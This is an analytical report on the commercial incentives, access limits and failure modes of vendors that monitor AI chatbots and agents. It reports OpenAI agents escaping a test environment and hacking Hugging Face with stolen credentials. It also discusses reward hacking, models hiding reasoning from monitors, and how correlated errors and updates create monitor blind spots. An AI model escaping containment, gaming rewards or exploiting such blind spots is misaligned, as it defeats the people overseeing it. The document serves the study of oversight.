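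A critic with a commercial motive can still be useful. A month before the bot report, Adalytics had found ads on an image-sharing site that hosted child sexual abuse material. Two US senators wrote to DoubleVerify, IAS, Google, Amazon and the bodies that certify such firms to ask how this had happened. DoubleVerify then expanded its monitoring, according to MediaPost's *DoubleVerify Expands Content Monitoring After Report Cites Tech*. Even the Media Rating Council, which thought the bot report was misleading, said it used Adalytics' work to challenge its own rules.

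Adalytics now depends partly on access as well. *BidSwitch opens Adalytics bidstream audits to supply partners at no cost* (Rijo, 2026) describes how BidSwitch, which earns money by routing ads between platforms, offers Adalytics' audits to the platforms that supply ad space. Taking part is voluntary, so a platform with a lot to hide can stay out.

Outsiders will no longer be able to see how much of DoubleVerify's money comes from the platforms it checks. Nielsen, whose audience figures set the price of much American television advertising, completed its purchase of the firm in December 2026, as afaqs! reported in *Nielsen completes acquisition of ad verification firm DoubleVerify* (2026). DoubleVerify had said it would stop publishing its accounts once the sale closed.

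### When a deployer pays

A deployer that pays a vendor to monitor a developer's model is in much the same position as a school. The deployer will blame the vendor for any faults that newspapers report, so the vendor is more likely to exaggerate the model's faults than to hide them. This is an inference, because no vendor of this kind has published its false alarm rate in live use.

A bank has more reason than a school to object to false alarms, because they can drive away customers, so its vendor has to care about precision too. Vendors are more likely to over-flag when the people in the conversations can't leave, such as employees using a company's chatbot or people applying for government benefits. Over-flagging is also more likely when the flagged person is penalized outside the client's business, as when someone passes a flag to the police.

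Deployers have better access than advertisers in one important way, because every prompt and response passes through their own products. They can show these to a vendor such as White Circle without asking the developer. Similarly, Gaggle can read pupils' chatbot role-play because the school controls the laptop or the account. It can't see the chats of a pupil who switches to a personal phone and a private account.

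A monitor might need more than the text of a conversation. The developer controls what the deployer learns about the model's internal workings and about changes to it. The developer can also see patterns that no single deployer can. Suppose a scammer spreads 50 requests evenly over ten companies' chatbots, all built on the same model. Each company's vendor sees five requests that may look harmless, while the developer could see all 50 if it linked the accounts. The developer could also offer deployers its own free filter, as some ad platforms do, which could leave outside vendors with fewer customers.

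Access to conversations will matter more when the monitoring company's client does not run the chatbot. OpenAI has introduced advertising, and DoubleVerify told its shareholders that it expects advertisers to want independent checks on ads inside AI services. An advertiser may want to know whether its ad appeared beside a conversation about suicide. It would have good reason to want an accurate answer, but OpenAI holds the conversations, so DoubleVerify could check only what OpenAI agreed to share.

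## How can a client control what its monitor sees, decides and says?

A client can control a monitor without asking it to hide anything. It can provide so much of the monitor's income that the monitor is afraid to displease it, or it can buy a share in the monitor. It can choose which records the monitor sees and forbid it to discuss them. It can also keep the power to decide what to do about a warning, which is probably the strongest of these controls because it works even when the monitor is honest and right. Each of them can lead to client capture, in which a monitor serves the party that pays it or gives it access at the expense of accurate reporting.

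### Income that is hard to replace

TaskUs, which reviews flagged content for OpenAI, earned a third of its revenue from Facebook in 2021. It warned investors that its largest client provided 26 percent of its revenue in 2025 and its five largest provided 45 percent. TaskUs did not name the largest client in that warning, so the client may not have been Facebook. TaskUs (2026) reported revenue of $314.7 million for the third quarter of 2026. If the largest client's share was still 26 percent, that client provided about $82 million of that revenue.

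This drop in dependence only slightly weakens the incentive to shade a report. When one client provided a third of the revenue, shading was profitable under the earlier inequality if the chance of getting caught was below 10 percent. On the same assumptions, a 26 percent share lowers that threshold to about 8 percent.

A client can put pressure on a vendor without canceling its contract. TaskUs's contracts typically run for one to three years and renew automatically, but clients can end some of them at their convenience and generally don't promise how much work they will send over the long term. A client that disliked a vendor's reports could send it fewer cases, and an outsider couldn't tell whether the client was punishing the vendor or saving money.

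Some clients have also restricted TaskUs's work for companies they see as competitors. They may have trade secrets to protect, but the restrictions make it harder for TaskUs to become less dependent on them by finding other clients. Such restrictions would matter a great deal in AI, where the few developers that run the most widely used models all compete with one another.

Penalties can also discourage a vendor from admitting its mistakes. Many of TaskUs's contracts set performance standards, and although they usually limit what it owes for mistakes, it has sometimes accepted unlimited liability for certain claims. Such terms give a vendor a reason to work carefully. But if the vendor later finds that it missed a dangerous conversation, admitting this may give its client grounds for a claim.

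One client can matter a lot to a vendor even if it provides little of the vendor's revenue. Facebook's $500 million a year was a small fraction of Accenture's income, but The Irish Times reported that the work gave Accenture an important foothold in Silicon Valley. Accenture internally called Facebook a "diamond client." Pierre Nanterme, then Accenture's chief executive, questioned the ethics of moderation in 2017, but nothing changed. In 2019 his successor, Julie Sweet, ordered a review. The executives who oversaw the Facebook account argued that the problems were manageable and the client was too lucrative to lose.

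Accenture kept Facebook as a client, but Sweet made some changes. Senior management had to approve any new moderation contract, and in 2020 Accenture listed moderation as a risk in its annual report for the first time.

The Accenture episode shows how hard it can be to give up a large client, even for a chief executive with doubts, when the managers who know the account best have the most to lose without it. Cognizant, though, gave up moderation that same year. The episode doesn't show that Accenture ever softened a report to Facebook, because its leaders were worried about harm to moderators and to the firm's reputation.

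### Investors, owners and rankings

White Circle, which sells filters to deployers, has investors who work at OpenAI and Anthropic. SiliconANGLE's *White Circle raises $11M* (2026) also lists Mehdi Ghissassi, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Olivier Pomel, who runs the software company Datadog. Investors can influence a young company through a board seat, or because it will need more money from them later. A small personal stake gives much less power, and an $11 million round with this many backers probably includes several small ones.

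White Circle's research is some evidence that it hasn't been lenient toward the companies that employ its investors. KillBench, its study of bias, covered models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and White Circle publicized the faults it found. But KillBench found bias in many companies' models, so the results did no particular harm to any one developer. A better test of White Circle's independence would be whether it publicizes a serious fault found only in OpenAI's model.

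A vendor that publicly compares models has another conflict of interest, because it is grading companies that might become its customers. It could go easy on a developer it hopes to sign, or be harsh to one that turned it down. White Circle's announced clients are deployers, so it has less reason to flatter developers than Alice would, whose customers include developers such as Cohere and the image-model company Black Forest Labs. Still, White Circle says its data can help clients choose between models, so its findings could lead clients to switch developers. Readers of any such ranking would want to know which ranked companies pay the vendor.

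A developer can also buy a stake in a vendor. When Meta took a large stake in Scale AI in 2025, some of Meta's competitors stopped using Scale, which prepares training data for AI developers. They presumably didn't want a rival to own part of a firm that knew about their work. A monitoring vendor would hold information at least as sensitive, including records of how a client's model had failed. If its other clients left after such a deal, the vendor would depend even more on the developer that had invested in it.

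### One firm for the test and the filter

Alice sells both a filter and the tests that clients run before and after launch. This gives it a reason to find many faults before launch, when they help sell the filter, and few afterwards, when they suggest that the filter doesn't work. There is no public evidence that Alice has slanted either test, and using one firm for both jobs has an advantage, because the firm can quickly update the filter to stop attacks that its testers discover.

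Alice's testing also has a technical weakness that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. The company uses the same collection of harmful material, called Rabbit Hole, to train its detectors and to design its test attacks, so an attack unlike anything in the collection could get past the detectors and also be missing from the tests.

Suppose 80 percent of real attacks resemble something in a vendor's collection. The filter stops 95 percent of those and 20 percent of the rest. Its overall recall is

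0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.80

or 80 percent. A test that draws only on the collection would give 95 percent. Alice says it updates Rabbit Hole continually, which should make the gap smaller, but the client can't measure the gap without attacks from somewhere else. It could hire a second firm for the tests after launch, or have its own staff write some of the attacks.

TaskUs's most important clients also generally buy several kinds of work from it, and OpenAI uses the firm for both customer support and moderation. If TaskUs quarrels with such a client over moderation, it could therefore lose the support work as well as the moderation contract.

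### What the monitor may see

OpenAI's models select the conversations that its outside moderators read. OpenAI has also begun letting independent researchers examine its safety work from inside the company, and the terms of that program are much better known than those of any moderation contract.

OpenAI's program of embedded assessments followed a security incident that the company revealed in July 2026. A group of its AI agents had got out of a test environment and used stolen login details to hack into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access." In November, the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four participants.

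These organizations assess how well OpenAI tests, protects and monitors its models, but they don't monitor users' conversations. For example, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks to find out how well the company's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without achieving the task's purpose.

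In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said that the access falls far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organizations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, who help outside researchers find blind spots. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

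Apollo Research may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. An unapproved employee who wants to report something awkward therefore can't give Apollo any details without OpenAI finding out, and may well decide to say nothing.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. The company also has good reasons for some limits, since its internal messages presumably contain security details and private information irrelevant to an assessment. But if OpenAI decides which people and records are relevant, the assessors will have trouble finding a problem that OpenAI has overlooked.

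A monitoring vendor faces the same difficulty with less public attention. Transluce published the conditions its staff will work under, so outsiders can take them into account when reading its findings. OpenAI and TaskUs have published nothing comparable about the conditions under which TaskUs reviews conversations.

### What the monitor may say

Many of the people who described Accenture's work for Facebook stayed anonymous because they had signed non-disclosure agreements and feared reprisals. When reporters asked the two companies about their partnership, neither company's statement named the other. A vendor that won't name its client in public is unlikely to publish the client's failures.

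OpenAI's assessors have more freedom. They may publish their findings after OpenAI has removed confidential information. OpenAI also wants time to fix any problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Computer security researchers often agree to such a delay, because a description of an unfixed security hole would help attackers. But many findings about a developer wouldn't help an attacker. If a report shows that OpenAI ignored a warning, a delay mainly gives the company time to prepare its answer.

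Employees who deal with outside evaluators can also get into trouble. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, while it investigated the Hugging Face break-in. METR published a detailed report in late August. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reported that, according to Korbak, the company told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he got no further details.

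OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust." It said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." It did not say publicly what information they had mishandled.

The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They wrote that the investigation was unprecedented, that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the work, and that Korbak had tried to follow the policies in place at the time. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. He said he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

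Wang's case involved an executive's email account, which she had permission to use for recruiting. The technical staff failed to remove her access when she no longer needed it. By her account, she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. All three denied leaking to the press. Only Korbak's dismissal clearly involved contact with an evaluator, and OpenAI disputes the reason for it.

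Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which account is right without seeing what its investigation found. A developer needs confidentiality rules, and an employee can break them while doing useful safety work. But even if OpenAI acted fairly, the dismissals could discourage others from talking to evaluators, because staff may not know exactly what the three did wrong. The researchers said former colleagues had already become afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to clarify how employees may work with outside organizations, which would help regardless of which account is right.

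### Tumbler Ridge and the decision not to call the police

A client may do nothing even when its monitor reports the right conversation. The Tumbler Ridge shooting is the best-documented example of what can happen after an AI monitor raises an alarm, although OpenAI monitored the shooter's account itself, without a vendor.

OpenAI confirms that its reviewers considered telling the police about the account in June 2025, and that the company decided only to ban it. After the shooting in February 2026, Altman apologized to the community for not alerting the police.

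The victims' lawyers give a much more damaging account of the decision. Seven families sued OpenAI and Altman in April 2026. In September, people who were at the school during the attack filed 30 more complaints, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). They say the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy under Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators.

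One complaint alleges that Lehane or someone who reported to him made the decision and that Altman approved it. The plaintiff makes this claim "on information and belief," which means the plaintiff believes it but doesn't know it firsthand.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision or that the investigators reported to him. The investigators report to Kwon, as does the legal department. Kwon also said that political and public relations concerns played no part. His denials are about who made the decision and why, so they don't settle whether the investigators recommended calling the police. A memo by researchers at McGill University reported that employees had at least debated it.

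Even if Kwon is right on every point, the company making the decision had its own interests at stake. Referring a user to the police takes staff time and may upset other users, who learn that OpenAI reads some chats and may pass them on. Staying silent harms the company only if the user goes on to hurt someone and the public finds out that the company had a warning.

The formula for a school monitor's alerts can include this. Let F be what a needless referral costs the company, M what a missed attack costs it if the public learns of the warning, and k the chance that the public does learn of it. A company that cared only about money would refer a user when the chance of an attack, p, satisfies

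p > F ÷ (F + k × M)

Suppose F is $10,000 and M is $100 million. If the public always found out, the company would refer anyone with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying out an attack. If the public found out only one time in 20, the threshold would rise to about 1 in 500. Kwon says his staff care deeply about keeping people safe, and they may well have ignored such calculations. But secrecy would still reduce the financial pressure on the company to act.

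A low threshold also does harm, which is a serious argument for caution. It would send the police more private conversations from people who were angry, frightened or writing fiction, and some of those people could be arrested, as a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee was over a joke.

OpenAI has changed its referral criteria. O'Leary wrote that a referral no longer depends on whether the user names a target, a method and a time. She also wrote, in a letter dated February 26, weeks after the shooting, that the company had begun to refine the criteria with outside experts "several months" earlier. So OpenAI may have been loosening its rules before the attack, while its June decision still stood. O'Leary did not say whether anyone had reviewed the accounts that were already banned, and the new criteria can't affect those cases without such a review.

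Outsiders still can't check the original decision. The government of British Columbia sued OpenAI in September, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). That will be hard to prove, because it depends on what the police would have done with the call. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). OpenAI did give the shooter's second account to the police. But until the chats become public or a court examines them, OpenAI remains the main source for its own claim that they showed no imminent plan.

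### A vendor with no right to escalate

A vendor's reviewer would probably have had even less influence than OpenAI's investigators, who worked for the company that made the decision and, if the plaintiffs are right, gave it a recommendation. An outside reviewer may only judge a case and never learn what the client did next. One moderator said that at Accenture, even contacting Facebook directly could lead to a reprimand.

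The reviewer could hardly act alone either. OpenAI's moderation platform keeps samples only during review, so a reviewer who began to worry a week later might no longer be able to read the conversation. If she called the police about someone she knew only from a few pages of text, she could break a confidentiality agreement and risk her job and her employer's contract.

Outsourcing also adds people who can stop a warning. Suppose everyone who handles a genuine warning passes it on 90 percent of the time, and each person decides independently. If it has to get past a reviewer, an investigator and an executive at the developer, it reaches the police 73 percent of the time (0.9³). If it must also get past a supervisor and an account manager at a vendor, the figure falls to 59 percent (0.9⁵). A genuine warning could easily get lost even if everyone meant well, though the extra people would also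 stop some false alarms.

A contract can give a vendor more power than this. Gaggle, for example, may contact the police when nobody at a school answers an urgent alert. This protects pupils when staff are asleep or on holiday, but it does not seem to cover a school that answers the alert and decides to do nothing, which is closer to what happened at OpenAI. A vendor that could overrule its client in such a case would need people trained to judge threats and would have to take responsibility for its own false alarms.

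OpenAI describes a process in which it decides when to notify the police. It doesn't mention any right for an outside reviewer to object or take the case elsewhere. Its contracts with TaskUs and Accenture might include one, but they are not public.

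## Does it help if the monitor is itself an AI model?

An AI model can read every conversation, which few clients could afford to have people do. It doesn't get tired or worry about losing its job over a low score. But the company that sells it still wants to keep the client, and the client often decides what the monitor looks for. Different AI monitors also tend to make the same mistakes, and an update can change how much they miss without anyone noticing.

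### What gets cheaper

Each decision by Cognizant's moderators in Phoenix cost roughly 38 cents in wages. At that rate, having people read the billion requests that White Circle claims to have handled would have cost about $380 million, nearly 35 times what the company raised in May. At the moderators' pace, reading the billion exchanges a day that Alice claims to process would take more than 4.5 million people.

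If a client changes a rule, it can also rerun an AI monitor on stored conversations, which would be too expensive with human readers.

An AI monitor's mistakes are more consistent than a human reviewer's, though. A tired reviewer may miss a threat that a colleague would have caught, while a filter that doesn't recognize a slang word for a drug will miss it in every conversation until somebody corrects the filter.

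The client keeps much of its control. White Circle uses the rules the client picks for both its tests and its live filters, so a rule the client leaves out is missing from both.

The user feedback that clients send White Circle to train its models is also likely to be one-sided, because people complain when a filter blocks a harmless message, but a scammer whose request gets through won't report it. Unless the vendor corrects for this, training on complaints could make a filter more lenient over time.

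Price and delay affect which messages a client checks. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI products, points out that blocking a bad request early saves the cost of running the main model. Checking the answer can delay the reply and doesn't save that cost, because the client has already paid to run the model. A client that wants to save money may therefore check only requests. It will then miss harmful answers to innocent-looking requests, such as an indecent picture from an image generator that was asked for something ordinary.

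### Four companion apps

Even when monitoring software is cheap, companies may not use it everywhere or measure how well it works. In October 2025, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, sent formal notices to four companies that offer AI companions, which are chatbots marketed as friends or romantic partners. It asked how they protected children, how many people worked on safety and how often their detection tools were wrong.

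The answers, in eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, cover July to September 2025:

| App | Trust and safety staff | Error rates of its tools |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 37, including 11 contracted moderators and 5 employed ones | No error rate, but it measured precision and recall |
| Chai | 6.5, including engineers and some contractors | "High", "medium" or "low", depending on the tool |
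| Nomi | None dedicated, out of 7 staff in total | No longer recorded for some tools, unknown for others |
| Chub AI | None dedicated | None available for any tool |

No company gave a numerical error rate. Character.AI had a good reason not to, because eSafety defined the error rate as the share of all predictions that are wrong, which can hide misses just as overall accuracy does. But the findings don't include Character.AI's precision or recall either.

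Nomi's answer is more worrying. More than a year earlier, it knew the error rates of some tools, but it then stopped recording the rates while still using the tools.

Chai relied on an outside partner to host one of its models and provide the safety mechanisms. The partner checked what users typed but not what the model answered. Chai itself checked the outputs of the other text, image and video models it used.

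The number of confirmed reports varied widely by app. Over the three months, Character.AI confirmed 3,164 reports about pornography, 1,527 about child sexual abuse and 642 about self-harm. Chai confirmed 504 about pornography, while Nomi confirmed only four across all three categories. All 47 reports that Chub AI confirmed came from trusted flaggers, outside experts whose reports a company takes especially seriously. The differences probably reflect audience size as well as the number of problems, and the counts exclude violations that nobody reported.

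eSafety did not verify the companies' answers, and all four companies are relatively small. Their record can't show how a developer such as OpenAI measures its filters. It does show that a company can run a popular chatbot without knowing how often its safety tools fail.

### Two monitors with the same blind spot

A client worried that a monitor will miss dangerous conversations might buy a second one. Suppose each monitor misses 20 percent of them. If their errors are independent, together they miss 4 percent (0.2 × 0.2). If they miss exactly the same conversations, they still miss 20 percent together.

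For cases in between, let m be the share that each monitor misses and c the correlation between their misses, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical:

share missed by both = m² + c × m × (1 − m)

With m at 0.2 and c at 0.5, the two monitors together miss 12 percent of dangerous conversations. In the earlier example of 1,500 dangerous conversations out of a million, they would miss 180, compared with 60 if their errors were independent.

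The client could easily believe the lower figure or an even better one. Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. A client can use two monitors in the same way:

estimated total = (found by A × found by B) ÷ found by both

Each monitor finds 1,200 of the 1,500 dangerous conversations. If their errors are independent, 960 appear on both lists, and the formula gives the correct total of 1,500. If c is 0.5, the overlap is 1,080 and the formula gives only 1,333. The monitors have found 1,320 between them, so the client would conclude that both missed about 13, when they actually missed 180.

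So it matters a lot how similar AI models' mistakes are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions from two public rankings of language models. The data included 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from Helm and 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions from a ranking run by Hugging Face.

When two models both answered a Helm question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33 percent. On Hugging Face's questions, most of which had ten options, the models picked the same wrong option 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

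Buying a monitor from a different company helps less than a client might hope. After allowing for accuracy, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company shared wrong answers more often than models from different companies, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 points on Hugging Face's questions. A shared basic design added about 8 points on Hugging Face's questions. These differences are small compared with how far the models' agreement exceeded chance. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

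Some monitors are even less independent. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) write in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that developers often build the monitors for their internal AI agents from their own models.

Part of the overlap may come from errors in the exams' answer keys. If a key is wrong, two good models can both give the right answer and both be marked wrong, which looks like a shared mistake. This would affect the most accurate models most. It probably can't explain all of the overlap, since nearly every pair of models, including many weak ones, agreed more than chance would predict.

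### A judge that favors its own kind

A monitor may also be too lenient toward a model that resembles it. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues had nine AI judges mark 39 models' free-form answers to 8,707 exam questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. The models also answered the same questions as multiple choice, so the researchers knew how accurate each model was and which mistakes it made.

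The researchers measured the similarity between two models using a formula like Cohen's kappa, in which the agreement expected by chance depends on the models' accuracy. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right on 81 percent of questions if their errors are independent, so the formula does not count that much agreement as similarity. It treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probability each model assigns to each option, so two models that are both nearly undecided count as similar even if they choose differently.

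All nine AI judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves. The correlation between marks and similarity averaged 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match. For example, a large model in Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67 percent of the answers from a large model in Meta's Llama family. But the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version, scoring 51 percent to the small Qwen model's 41 percent.

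Some of the correlation arises because good models both resemble the judge and deserve high marks. When Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.45 for the four largest judges and between 0.60 and 0.65 for the five smaller ones. Vendors that sell live filtering have reason to use small models, which are fast and cheap, so the bias may be worst in the products where price and delay matter most.

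Kim and colleagues explain how such a bias can arise without any preference for a brand. A judge without an answer key has to compare each answer with its own. It passes wrong answers that it would also have given, which inflates the scores of weaker models, and fails right answers to questions it would have got wrong, which lowers the scores of stronger ones. A cheap monitor that watches a much better model could therefore raise false alarms as well as miss faults.

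The problem may grow as models improve. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. The difficulty of the questions explained little of this trend.

Neither team tested commercial monitors, and recognizing a scam is different from answering an exam question. Both papers date from the first half of 2025, before today's models. The results are a good reason not to assume that two monitors err independently, but they don't provide a value of c for any pair of products. A client could estimate c for a pair by giving both monitors the same known violations and counting how many both miss.

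Shared errors can also harm innocent users. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, compared with the roughly 0.3 percent expected if the rankings were unrelated. Some of them were presumably poor candidates whom any sensible ranking would reject. Similarly, a novelist whose violent scenes set off one company's filter might find that most other companies' filters block her too.

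### When an update changes the results

Suppose a monitor correctly flags 800 of the 1,000 harmful answers that a model gives in a day. The developer then updates the model, and correct flags fall to 400 a day. The new model may be giving half as many harmful answers, or it may be giving just as many in a style that the monitor detects only 40 percent of the time. The client sees the same drop either way, and both the developer and the vendor would rather believe that the model has improved.

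Repeating an old test wouldn't show whether the monitor still catches the updated model's violations, because the test contains the old model's answers. The client needs many new answers from the updated model, and people to label them. With 100 known violations, the margin of error on a recall of 80 percent is about 8 points either way, so a fall to 75 percent could be mistaken for chance.

Some recent model updates have made monitoring harder. Many monitors read the reasoning that a model writes down before it answers. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor that depends on this reasoning could miss more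 misbehavior after the model it watches is upgraded, even if the monitor is unchanged.

Updates to the monitor can also let dangerous messages through. Many filters give each message a score, and the client blocks everything above a certain number, such as 0.7. If the vendor retrains the filter and a dangerous message that used to score 0.75 now scores 0.65, the message gets through even though the client hasn't changed its setting.

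The Next Web reported that White Circle's product flags "model drift," or changes in a model's behavior over time. That could help a client notice changes in a developer's model, but the client would need another way to detect changes in White Circle's own models. The client could compare a filter's scores before and after an update, but Mozilla.ai's *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, the documentation for a tool that helps people choose filters, treats two scores as comparable only if they come from the same version of the test data.

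### A vendor's own benchmark

A buyer who can't test filters may rely on a benchmark, a standard test that ranks them. White Circle published one, *CircleGuardBench*, in May 2025, together with two of its own models. The company said these models beat Google's ShieldGemma, Meta's PromptGuard and OpenAI's tools on all key metrics.

The test covers 17 kinds of harm, from financial fraud to weapon-building. White Circle collected harmful requests and used software to reword them into jailbreaks, which are meant to get past a model's safeguards. A language model wrote many versions of each request, other models discarded the weak ones, and the software kept any version that got a harmful answer from the target model.

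The scoring depends partly on F1, a common measure that combines precision, P, and recall, R:

F1 = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R)

White Circle multiplies several F1 scores together and adjusts the result for errors and slowness. A filter that makes no mistakes but exceeds the time limit can score at most 0.7. If there are three F1 scores and the fastest filter gets no time penalty, that filter would score 0.89³, or about 0.705, with 89 percent precision and recall on all three. It would rank above the slower filter that makes no mistakes, although it misses 11 percent of the harmful messages.

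Penalizing slowness makes sense for chatbots, because users won't wait long for a reply. But speed matters little to a client that reviews conversations overnight. White Circle wrote a test that rewards the real-time filtering it sells. It explains the rule openly, so buyers can at least decide whether the ranking suits their purpose.

White Circle's method of cleaning the data may also make the test too easy. Three AI models, Gemini 2.0, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2, judged whether each response was harmful, and White Circle removed the responses on which they disagreed. This probably removed many borderline cases, which are hard for a filter too. The method also kept any response that all three models misjudged, and AI models make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict.

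Other companies can enter White Circle's *CircleGuardBench Leaderboard* by running the test themselves and sending the results to White Circle for validation. The leaderboard lists models from Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, among others, and anyone can download many of them and repeat the test. White Circle's own winning results may be accurate, but they are harder to check because the company had released no models on its Hugging Face page by June 2026, so outsiders would have to go through the company to check them.

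Some benchmarks come from organizations that don't compete on them. For example, researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre created GuardBench. According to IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, IBM's filters took six of the top ten places. This is better evidence than a win on IBM's own benchmark would be. But companies are more likely to publicize a ranking when they have done well, so a buyer who reads only vendors' announcements will overestimate how well their products perform.

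Independent testers also have to choose what to reward. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (2026) evaluated 14 freely available filters on 79,331 samples and treated recall as the critical measure because missing harmful content is riskier than raising a false alarm. A slow but thorough filter could score well on that test and poorly on White Circle's.

### Reading the model's internal activity

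Another kind of monitor examines a model's internal calculations while the model runs. It might detect a problem that never appears in the model's text, which is increasingly useful as models write down less of their reasoning. It may also make different mistakes from a monitor that reads only text, because it uses different evidence, but this would need testing.

Anthropic already runs monitors of this kind in production, built on tools that translate a model's internal activity into readable text. But Lindsey, writing for the company's interpretability team in December 2026, said that the tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. The admission is fairly credible because Anthropic would have gained by making the tools sound more reliable. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), likewise warns that many monitoring techniques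 are new and that researchers have little understanding of how well they work.

Outside firms are developing these monitors too. Goodfire, one of the four organizations in OpenAI's embedded assessment program, has built detectors for reward hacking. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking and that the detectors can detect that signal in real time and at scale. The company sells products for studying how AI models work internally, so it has a commercial interest in this result.

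A monitor that reads a model's internal activity needs access that a deployer's vendor usually doesn't have. If these monitors become much better than those that read text, vendors, including those that deployers pay, will depend more on developers for access.

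## What happens to the conversations a vendor holds?

A monitoring vendor can judge every conversation correctly and still harm the people in it if the text leaks. Vendors have a reason to keep old conversations despite this risk, because they can use them to improve their products. Auditors also need old conversations to find what a monitor missed, so deleting them early protects users but can hide the vendor's mistakes.

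### Why vendors gain by keeping more

A live filter needs a message for a fraction of a second, and a human reviewer needs a conversation until the case and any appeal are over. After that, the conversation is still valuable to the vendor, which can use real scams and threats to train its detectors or test a new version of its filter.

Suppose keeping a million conversations for an extra year is worth $50,000 to a vendor, and storage costs $1,000. There is a 1 percent chance of a leak, which would cost the vendor $2 million in lost business and do $20 million of harm to users. The vendor's expected cost is $21,000, so it gains by keeping the conversations. With the harm to users included, the expected cost is $221,000, so deleting them would be better overall.

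This incentive is inferred from how the products work. It isn't evidence that Alice, White Circle or any other vendor keeps more than it should.

Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a vendor that processes personal data for a client may use it only on the client's documented instructions, as Christakis explains in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (2026). But clients may willingly let the vendor train on the data, because a better filter helps them too. White Circle's clients do this when they send it user feedback.

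Deleting a conversation doesn't reliably remove its influence on a model that has already trained on it. Opting out may not prevent training either. Christakis found that most of the chatbot companies he studied reserve the right to use conversations for safety purposes, such as training classifiers to detect abuse, even when a user has opted out of model training.

### Project Lily

In September 2026, Cox reported in 404 Media that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes in full, and rate the replies. Internally, OpenAI called the work Project Lily. Leaked documents showed the contractors training ChatGPT to flatter users less and to stop describing itself as if it were human.

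The project was meant to improve ChatGPT's answers, not to find dangerous users or check a safety system. It is still relevant to monitoring because it also gave outside workers private conversations after software had tried to remove personal details. OpenAI's safety reviewers may well see more than these contractors did, because they also examine a user's past behavior and mainly read conversations that software has flagged.

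The contractors did not see usernames, and OpenAI said it tried to remove personal information before they read anything. It acknowledged to Cox that sensitive details could still get through. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the contractors could see a summary of what ChatGPT remembered about the user. The summary sometimes showed what the person had used the chatbot for before and where they might live.

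Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models. According to Constantin, it does this only for users who have switched on the setting that allows it, and it says it removes account identifiers first. But Christakis found in February 2026 that all five chatbots he studied, including Anthropic's Claude, trained on consumers' chats by default, so some users may have the setting on without having thought about it.

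Contractors sometimes see personal details because their work requires it. Meta told Fortune (2025) that contractors who help personalize its AI may see certain personal information, within the limits of its privacy policies.

### What the filter leaves behind

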